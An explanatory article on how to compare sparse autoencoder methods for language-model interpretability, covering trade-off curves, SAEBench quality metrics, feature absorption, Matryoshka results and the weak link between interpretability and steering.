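# How to judge whether a new dictionary-learning method is better when quality metrics conflict

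## Sparse dictionaries and the trade-off curve each method produces

Dictionary learning techniques represent a signal as a sum of a few items from a large learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers first used them in the 1990s, on natural images and other signals. More recently, they have applied them to neural networks, mostly large language models, hoping to break the networks' internal numbers into pieces a person can understand. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained for this purpose. New methods for training SAEs appear often, and researchers report scores for each that measure different things. A new method that improves one score frequently worsens another, so it can be hard to say whether it is better than the old one.

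A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token. A single entry of that vector, or neuron, seems rarely to stand for one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how a network often packs many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, which makes the neuron useless as a unit of explanation, and offers a reason. Among vectors with $n$ entries, at most $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present in any one input, the network can give each concept its own direction and store many more concepts than it has neurons, with only a little interference between them.

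If that is right, we should look for the directions and assume that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons. SAEs do not strictly depend on it, because an accurate, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful regardless of why it exists.

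### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of mostly zero coefficients, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

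Here $\mathbf{x}$ has $n$ entries and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ has $M$, where $M$ is usually several times larger than $n$. Each of the $M$ units is a latent. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder's weights and biases. The function $\sigma$ sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero; in the simplest case it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ that belongs to latent $i$, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. So the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the offset plus a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active, meaning those with $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0$. (Some recipes also subtract $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from $\mathbf{x}$ before encoding.)

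Older dictionary methods searched separately for the best coefficients on each input, which is too slow for a modern language model. The encoder replaces that search with a single fast calculation.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

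The first term is the squared error, the sum of squared differences between the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The second is a sparsity penalty $S$, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. The standard choice for $S$ is the L1 norm, $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$, which is the sum of the coefficients. Researchers use it instead of the number of active latents because that number stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so it gives no useful gradient for training.

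This substitute causes two problems. First, halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Training recipes usually prevent this by forcing each $\mathbf{d}_i$ to have length one. Second, the penalty not only reduces the number of active latents but also makes their coefficients too small, which is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose correct coefficient is 1. Training minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, whose minimum is at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the SAE's coefficient is 1/2.

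### A small worked case

Suppose activations have three entries and the dictionary has four directions, $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_4 = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with each direction, adds a bias of $-1$ and applies the ReLU. The decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is zero.

For $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1, 2)$ the dot products are 2, 2.2, 1 and $-0.4$. After the bias they are 1, 1.2, 0 and $-1.4$, and after the ReLU they are 1, 1.2, 0 and 0. Two latents are active. The reconstruction is

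$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 1 \times (1, 0, 0) + 1.2 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1,\ 0.72,\ 0.96),$$

and the squared error is $1^2 + 0.28^2 + 1.04^2 = 2.16$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the whole loss on this input would be $2.16 + 0.5 \times 2.2 = 3.26$.

We can judge the size of the 2.16 squared error by comparing it with the error from guessing the average activation. If that average is the zero vector, the guess has a squared error of $2^2 + 1^2 + 2^2 = 9$. The SAE leaves $2.16/9 = 0.24$ of that unexplained, so it explains 0.76.

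If the same two latents stay active but keep their full dot products, 2 and 2.2, the reconstruction becomes $(2, 1.32, 1.76)$, the squared error falls to 0.16, and the explained share rises to 0.98. The bias of $-1$ that turned off the third latent had also reduced the other two activations by 1 each. Much of the work on SAE architectures since 2024 has tried to avoid this kind of shrinkage.

### Four standard measurements

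L0 is the number of active latents on an input, averaged over many inputs. In the worked case it is 2. Lower means sparser.

The width, $M$, is the number of latents in the dictionary, and it can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Explained variance is the calculation above carried out over a whole dataset. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use, it is

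$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. The fraction being subtracted is the unexplained variance, which also goes by the names normalised error and fraction of variance unexplained.

Loss recovered looks past the activation to the language model's behaviour. The researcher runs the model, replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers finish, and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. The measure of prediction is the cross-entropy, $CE$, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that really came next. Then

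$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}},$$

where $CE_{\text{original}}$ comes from the untouched model and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ from a model whose activation at that layer is all zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. If the three values were 3.4 with the SAE, 3.0 for the original and 11.0 with zeros, the score would be $1 - 0.4/8 = 95\%$. The size of that last number depends heavily on how badly zeros break the model. Some researchers prefer to report the plain increase in cross-entropy, here 0.4.

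A dictionary can score well on explained variance but poorly on loss recovered, or the reverse, because the model may barely use some of the variance in its activations and rely heavily on a small remainder.

### How the main architectures control sparsity

Six designs come up again and again in the literature, and they differ mainly in what decides which latents are active.

- ReLU SAEs, the original design, rely on the L1 penalty, and the researcher raises or lowers $\lambda$ until L0 is about right.
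- Gated SAEs split the encoder into one part that decides which latents are on and another that estimates how strongly, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models at scale, keep the $k$ largest coefficients on each input and zero the rest, so no penalty is necessary and L0 is simply $k$.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, so that $k$ is an average and an individual input can use more or fewer.
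- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each latent, zero everything below it, leave everything above it at full strength, and penalise the count of active latents directly by means of an approximate gradient.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, borrow their sparsity rule from another design (BatchTopK in the main experiments) and change the error term, so that the first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group containing them, and so on up to the full dictionary.

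A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 would produce the second result in the worked case, where the third latent is off and the other two are at full strength. TopK with $k = 2$ and no bias gives the same answer on that input, but the two would differ on other inputs. TopK uses two latents whether the activation is simple or complicated, whereas "BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" reports an SAE that used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

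### Why a method gives a curve

Each of these designs requires choosing a setting, $\lambda$ or $k$, that moves L0 and the error in opposite directions. In the worked example, keeping only the largest coefficient, 2.2, gives the reconstruction $(0, 1.32, 1.76)$ and explains 0.54 of the variance, while keeping two coefficients explains 0.98.

An SAE allowed 50 active latents can build anything it could build with 20, by leaving the other 30 at zero. So the lowest achievable error cannot rise as the limit grows, and in practice it falls. An SAE with no active latents outputs only its constant offset, which at best explains nothing beyond the mean. As the number of active latents approaches the number of entries in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial and the decomposition is no longer usefully sparse. The interesting SAEs are between these extremes, and the mathematics doesn't determine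 which of them is right.

Researchers therefore train the same method several times at different settings and plot the results. For JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues varied $\lambda$; for TopK they varied $k$. They held the width at about 131,000 latents and drew one curve for each architecture at each site in Gemma 2 9B. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, plot such a sweep for SAEs on GPT-2 small. As expected, L0 falls and the squared error rises as $\lambda$ increases. The horizontal axis of the plot is the trained SAE's L0 rather than $\lambda$, because the same $\lambda$ can give different sparsity on different models. To get JumpReLU SAEs with L0 near 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues needed $\lambda$ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02,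 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B.

In some plots in the Gated SAE paper, a less sparse SAE scores worse than a sparser one from the same sweep, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. The less sparse SAE is worse on both measures, so nobody would choose it. The method's frontier is the set of SAEs left after discarding all such cases.

Changing the dictionary's width also shifts the whole curve. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalised error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations as a function of width and $k$. At a width of 131,072, it gives an error of about 0.42 for $k = 32$ and 0.34 for $k = 128$. Increasing the width to about a million at $k = 32$ gives 0.36, which is most of the same improvement with no extra active latents. A curve of error against L0 therefore applies only to a particular width, and curves at different widths are hard to compare.

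### Two methods, six SAEs

Suppose a laboratory is comparing an old method, A, with a new one, B. It trains three SAEs with each method, all of the same width and on the same activations, and chooses settings that give L0 values of 20, 50 and 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| L0 | Unexplained variance, method A | Unexplained variance, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
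| 100 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Lower is better in every column. As (L0, error) pairs, A has the points (20, 0.30), (50, 0.22) and (100, 0.16), and B has (20, 0.27), (50, 0.21) and (100, 0.17). Both methods have lower error when more latents are active. B is ahead by 0.03 at 20 active latents and by 0.01 at 50, but behind by 0.01 at 100, so the curves cross somewhere between 50 and 100. A paper could truthfully favour B by reporting its 10% lower error at L0 = 20, or favour A by reporting its lower error at L0 = 100. The two differences of 0.01 may also be due to chance and could change sign if the laboratory trained everything again.

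### No answer key

Researchers have no list of the concepts a language model uses, so they can't check a dictionary against one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of labels as the reason researchers train on sparsity and reconstruction, which are proxy metrics, or measurable stand-ins for a quality that nobody can observe directly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, accordingly treats recovery of the true structure as an endpoint separate from the training loss. Researchers can measure recovery on synthetic data, where they wrote the dictionary themselves, but for a language model they have to argue that it happened.

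Sparsity and reconstruction error are only proxies for how well an SAE explains the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible activation. It would sit at the ideal corner of the plot, with an L0 of 1 and no error, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the model.

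Milder versions of this happen at ordinary widths. Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, and the two often occur together. An SAE that also represents them separately uses two active latents for a red triangle. An SAE with a single "red triangle" latent uses one and achieves the same reconstruction, so it has a better L0 even though it describes the model less accurately. Bussmann and colleagues list this among several distortions caused by optimizing for sparsity, and say the distortions get worse as dictionaries grow.

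If B beats A at L0 = 20, B may have found better directions, or it may be better at merging features that should be separate. The table is consistent with both explanations, so researchers add other scores, such as how well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active, or how well a single latent picks out a labelled concept. These scores are also proxies. The first depends on the language model that writes and applies the descriptions, and the second covers only concepts that already have labels.

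## What the quality metrics measure and where they disagree

SAEBench scores the same set of SAEs on eight quality metrics: loss recovered, autointerp, sparse probing, feature absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and unlearning. The metrics differ in what they test and in which half of the SAE they evaluate, the encoder or the decoder.

An SAE can have a good encoder and a bad decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, took a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder directions among the latents, so that almost every latent still activated at the right times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Three of the six metrics tested didn't detect the damage.

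| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Higher is better in every row. Autointerp and both kinds of sparse probing use only the encoder, while the other three metrics also need the decoder. This test did not include absorption or unlearning, but both use the decoder directions.

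### Autointerp and sparse probing

For autointerp, Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents, excluding dead ones, which never activate. For each latent, a language model receives text that activates it, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 unmarked sequences activate the latent. Ten of the sequences are random, two are the latent's strongest examples, and two are drawn from the rest of its activating text, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.

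A high score therefore requires latents whose activity follows a pattern that can be described briefly, whether or not the model uses that pattern. A judge can also score well without knowing anything about the latent. If a latent is silent on all ten random sequences, a judge that always answers "silent" is right 10 times out of 14, or 71%. In Chanin's experiment, an SAE with random weights, tuned to the same L0 as the real one in the table, scored 0.69, only 0.10 below the real SAE's 0.79.

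Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept instead of a latent. The SAEBench version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether code is in a given programming language. It averages each latent's activity over the text and picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on those $k$ averages and measures its accuracy on new examples. Karvonen and colleagues use $k$ of 1, 2 and 5, and mostly report results for $k = 1$.

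An SAE scores well at $k = 1$ only if a single latent separates the two classes. If it has split "French text" into separate latents for French news, French recipes and so on, it scores badly. A latent that also responds to something unrelated can still score well if the dataset doesn't contain the unrelated thing.

The sae-probes variant comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It uses 113 datasets, including some whose labels are hard for any classifier to predict, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. It takes the SAE's activations at the last token instead of averaging them over the text, and it sets the classifier's regularisation strength by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out parts of the training data.

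Kantamneni and colleagues built this collection to test whether SAEs help with classification. On Gemma 2 9B, they added SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. The SAE probe was chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, and adding it slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no average advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. A good sparse-probing score therefore indicates that a concept is concentrated in a few latents, not that the SAE detects it better than a classifier trained on the raw activation.

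### Feature absorption

Absorption is a fault that training for sparsity actively encourages. It arises when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "short" has the direction $(0, 1)$. The activation for most S-words is $(1, 0)$, and for the word "short" it is $(1, 1)$. An SAE with one latent for each direction uses two active latents to reconstruct "short". Another SAE has the same direction for its first latent but $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ for its second. On "short", the second latent is active at $\sqrt{2}$, the first is inactive, and the reconstruction is still exactly $(1, 1)$. The encoder can do this by computing the first latent as the activation's first entry minus its second, which is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short".

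Both SAEs have zero error. If a quarter of inputs start with S and 5% of all inputs are "short", the non-absorbing SAE has an average of $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ active latents and the absorbing one has $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$. Absorption also lowers the L1 penalty, from 0.30 to about 0.27. A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so it would use the freed latent to represent something else and get a lower error instead. Either way, the absorbing SAE looks better on the curve of error against L0, even though its "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short".

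In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a four-latent SAE on artificial data with these same frequencies. The SAE recovered all four underlying features when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbing solution when the second feature occurred only with the first. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

The same thing happens in real SAEs. In one trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that looks like a good detector of words starting with S but doesn't activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Turning it off made the model worse at naming the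 word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. Someone who had read only the main latent's examples would have wrongly expected it to activate on "short".

Their metric uses the 26 first-letter tasks, because the right answers are known. A linear classifier trained on the raw activations supplies a direction $\mathbf{p}$ for each letter, and sparse probing finds the main latents for that letter. They counted absorption only when the main latents were entirely silent and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. SAEBench has a looser version that also catches partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. On tokens where the main latents supply less of the letter direction than the activation contains, the score is

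$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}.$$

The score uses both the coefficients $f_i$ and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, so it depends on both the encoder and the decoder of the SAE. If the main latents contribute 0.2 along $\mathbf{p}$ and other latents contribute 0.6, the score is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Tokens that show no absorption score zero. SAEBench averages the score over all tokens the classifier gets right and reports one minus the average, so that higher is better.

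Low absorption can result from a defect in the SAE. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have relatively little absorption. After the team improved the training recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most of any architecture. Karvonen and colleagues think the earlier SAEs scored well on absorption because many of their latents were dead.

The opposite collapse can also happen, with specific concepts disappearing into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also call this absorption in *HiPACE*. For an idealised model, they derive how large the sparsity penalty must be before one shared direction gives a lower loss than separate latents for the specific concepts.

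### Metrics that edit the model's activations

The remaining four metrics change some latents and look at what happens.

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. Karvonen and colleagues encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", train a mask that selects some latents, copy their values from Tokyo to Paris, and put the decoded result back into the model. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the target fact and for preserving the others, over attributes of cities and Nobel laureates. For comparison, a supervised method that could learn its own directions scored 0.87.

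A high RAVEL score requires latents that separate related attributes and whose decoder directions causally affect the model's answers. The latents don't have to contain the whole concept, because changing a few important ones can be enough to change an answer even if many others carry the same information.

SCR and TPP are stricter about this, because they set latents to zero. If part of a concept is elsewhere in the dictionary, it survives. SCR begins with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data, for example one in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The procedure finds the latents most responsible for predicting gender, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier's accuracy for profession on balanced data:

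$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and the clean classifier reaches 0.95, SCR is $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$. To do well, an SAE has to keep gender in a small number of latents, and those latents must not carry much information about profession.

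TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. It trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, then zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class minus the average drop for the others. If accuracy falls by 30 percentage points for the accountant classifier and by an average of 4 for the others, the score is 0.26. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report both metrics with 20 latents zeroed, few enough for a person to inspect.

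SCR and TPP normally add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation after the edit, so poor reconstruction doesn't directly lower their scores. RAVEL leaves the error out.

Unlearning tests whether an SAE can remove dangerous knowledge. The procedure looks for latents that are often active on texts about hazardous biology but almost never on Wikipedia text, and forces 10 or 20 of them to a large negative value whenever they activate. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects such as geography and American history. Of 16 combinations of settings, the procedure keeps those that leave accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99%, and picks the one with the lowest accuracy on biology. A good score requires a few latents specific to the dangerous material, with decoder directions that disrupt the model's answers on it. This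 is the narrowest of the eight metrics because it covers a single topic. Gemma 2 2B knew too little to be worth testing on most of the other unlearning datasets.

### The Matryoshka reversal

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with seven architectures. Six were described earlier, and the seventh, p-annealing, is a ReLU design whose penalty shifts during training from the L1 norm towards a count of active latents. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Half were trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and half on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

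On loss recovered, the widest Gemma SAEs with L0 below 100 ranked, from best to worst, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences shrank, although p-annealing and ReLU stayed behind. Anyone judging by loss recovered alone would have chosen BatchTopK over Matryoshka.

Matryoshka ranked first on most of the other metrics. In the usual L0 range of roughly 40 to 200, it had the best scores for absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, with leads of 30–40% on absorption and SCR. It also ranked first on sparse probing according to the paper, but "near best" according to the project's own summary. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often lost its advantage, and ReLU SAEs in that range had the best single-latent probing scores overall.

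At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 72%, but Matryoshka's absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK spread the average first letter over three latents, while Matryoshka used one. Their autointerp scores were comparable.

This reversal comes at least partly from the training objective, which makes the first group of latents reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose that in the "short" example the first group contains only the "starts with S" latent. If this latent is inactive on "short", the first group reconstructs $(1, 1)$ as $(0, 0)$, with a squared error of 2. If it is active, the reconstruction is $(1, 0)$ and the error is 1. The extra error term penalizes absorption, so the general latent stays active. But then the SAE uses two latents on "short" where a BatchTopK SAE can use one,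 and at the same L0 it has fewer left for everything else. We should therefore expect its overall reconstruction to be worse, and Bussmann and colleagues say they expected this.

Absorption, which a researcher could measure, is another possible source of B's lower error at L0 = 20 in the invented comparison of methods A and B.

The results behind this reversal are not equally strong evidence for Matryoshka. The absorption result is large, but the method was designed to prevent absorption, so it mostly confirms that the design works. SCR and TPP are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2025, because Chanin has since found that both fail basic validity checks at their usual settings. RAVEL and sparse probing are more independent of the design, though architectures differ little on sparse probing. There is still a good case that a slightly worse reconstruction can come with a more useful dictionary,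 at least on Gemma 2 2B at large widths.

On Pythia-160M, the SCR advantage disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it also means the ranking of methods on this metric depends on the language model.

### No single best sparsity or width

The best settings for a method also depend on the metric. The table shows the tendencies Karvonen and colleagues report and how Matryoshka compares with other methods in the usual L0 range.

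| Metric | L0 that tends to score best | Matryoshka's standing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High | Fifth of seven below L0 = 100 |
| Autointerp | Low | Comparable to BatchTopK |
| Absorption | High | First |
| Sparse probing | Moderate | First or near first |
| SCR | Moderate | First |
| TPP | High, above 400 | First |
| RAVEL | High, above 400 | First |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They had not expected TPP and RAVEL scores to peak at L0 values so far above the usual range. They guess that when few latents are active, each one has to represent several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to separate.

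In the first-letter tasks, Chanin and colleagues found that at low L0 a letter's latent is rarely active on the wrong words but misses many of the right ones. At high L0 it misses fewer but is active on more of the wrong words. The L0 that best balanced the two errors was about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the second half, and it also varied between letters. On the harder tasks in sae-probes, Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with higher L0, which doesn't quite match the moderate optimum in the table. They used a larger model and more latents per probe, so the two results may not conflict, but the best L0 for sparse probing depends on the probing test.

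Changing dictionary width produces a sharper conflict between the metrics. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and autointerp generally improved for every architecture. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most architectures but generally improved for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues saw similar trends in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, which has widths of up to a million latents. Its wider SAEs had better loss recovered and autointerp but worse absorption, SCR and TPP.

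SCR scores probably get worse with width because a wider dictionary has more specific latents, and so more places for a general concept to split or be absorbed. A less likely cause is that setting 20 latents to zero removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. When Karvonen and colleagues varied that number from 5 to 500, most architectures still got worse with width. ReLU was an exception and improved from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, but it had the lowest SCR scores to begin with.

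This would also explain why autointerp scores move the other way. A latent for one word is easy to describe. A "starts with S, except short" latent loses almost nothing on autointerp, because the judge will describe it as "words starting with S" and will be wrong only if "short" appears among the ten random sequences. Autointerp checks whether the description fits the places where a latent is active, but hardly ever tests the places where it should have been active and wasn't. A wider dictionary can therefore have latents that are individually easier to interpret, yet be a less reliable guide to what the model represents.

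### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

Researchers want readable latents partly so they can use them to control the model. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, so that a "cake" latent makes it talk about cake. If autointerp were a good proxy for usefulness, SAEs with higher autointerp scores would be better for steering.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are more useful for steering. Their 90 SAEs had about 16,000 latents each and covered five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820, and three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They measured interpretability with the SAEBench autointerp score. They measured steering with the AxBench benchmark, in which a language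 model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau_b$. Without ties, $\tau_b$ is the share of SAE pairs in which the one with the higher autointerp score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

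Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau_b$ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability is therefore related to steering performance, but too weakly to be used to choose an SAE.

$\tau_b$ also varied a lot between subsets. Within single architectures, it ranged from 0.32 for BatchTopK to 0.42 for JumpReLU, except for Gated SAEs, where it was −0.20 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When SAEs were grouped by sparsity, it fell from 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 to 0.35 at 80 and 0.18 at both 160 and 320, and was slightly negative above that.

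The figures at matched sparsity are the most relevant for comparing two methods, and they average only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Even these figures don't compare architectures alone, because each group of 15 SAEs combines five architectures with three language models, and some of the agreement or disagreement may come from the language models.

There is little reason to expect autointerp and steering scores to agree closely. Autointerp evaluates the encoder, as the shuffling experiment showed, while steering uses the decoder's directions. An SAE with a shuffled decoder would therefore keep its autointerp score but steer towards the wrong concepts. Ordinary training links the encoder and decoder, but it doesn't guarantee that a latent that activates in a clear pattern also has a strong and specific effect on the model's output.

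Wang and colleagues then checked whether the correlation would be stronger without latents that barely affect the output. They selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. This more than doubled the average steering score on each model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, but the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

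They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best. The evidence for this is weaker than for the first result, because the steering score now came from a few selected latents in each SAE, while the interpretability score still described the whole SAE. An SAE's average interpretability could easily fail to predict how well its best latents steer, even if the more interpretable ones among them steered better. A direct test would compare the interpretability and steering of each latent.

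## Comparing methods at equal sparsity, width and training cost

In the invented comparison, the SAEs of methods A and B have the same width and use the same training activations, so a real difference between their curves should come from the methods. Published comparisons don't always meet these conditions, and a mismatch can put one curve below the other even when the methods are equally good.

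### Conditions that have to match

L0 is the obvious quantity to match, but it is easy to match it slightly wrong. Researchers set the L0 of a TopK SAE directly, whereas the L0 of a ReLU, Gated or JumpReLU SAE depends on its penalty. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionary methods on DINOv2, a vision model. In its group of SAEs with an L0 of about 32, the TopK SAEs have exactly 32 and the ReLU SAEs have 29.

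Small gaps in L0 like this can matter. Method A's error falls by about 0.0027 per extra latent between L0 values of 20 and 50, and by 0.0012 between 50 and 100. Near 50, a gap of four to eight latents changes A's error by about 0.01, which is B's entire lead there. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that adjusts the sparsity penalty during training until the SAE reaches a target L0. Without such a controller, a researcher can plot each SAE at the L0 it reached and interpolate.

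A difference in width is a bigger problem. By the formula Gao and colleagues fitted, a new method tested with a dictionary eight times as wide would have about 14% less error at 32 active latents, even if the method itself were no improvement. Dictionaries of the same width can also differ in how many of their latents are useful. Matching pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. In *Beyond SAEs*, they had 352 duplicated latents, compared with 3 for TopK.

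Researchers can't match both training data and compute when they compare SAEs of different widths. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE in SAEBench for the same number of steps. The compute per step grows in proportion to width, so SAEs with 65,000 latents used 16 times as much compute as those with 4,000. Some of the improvement in loss recovered at larger widths may come from the extra compute.

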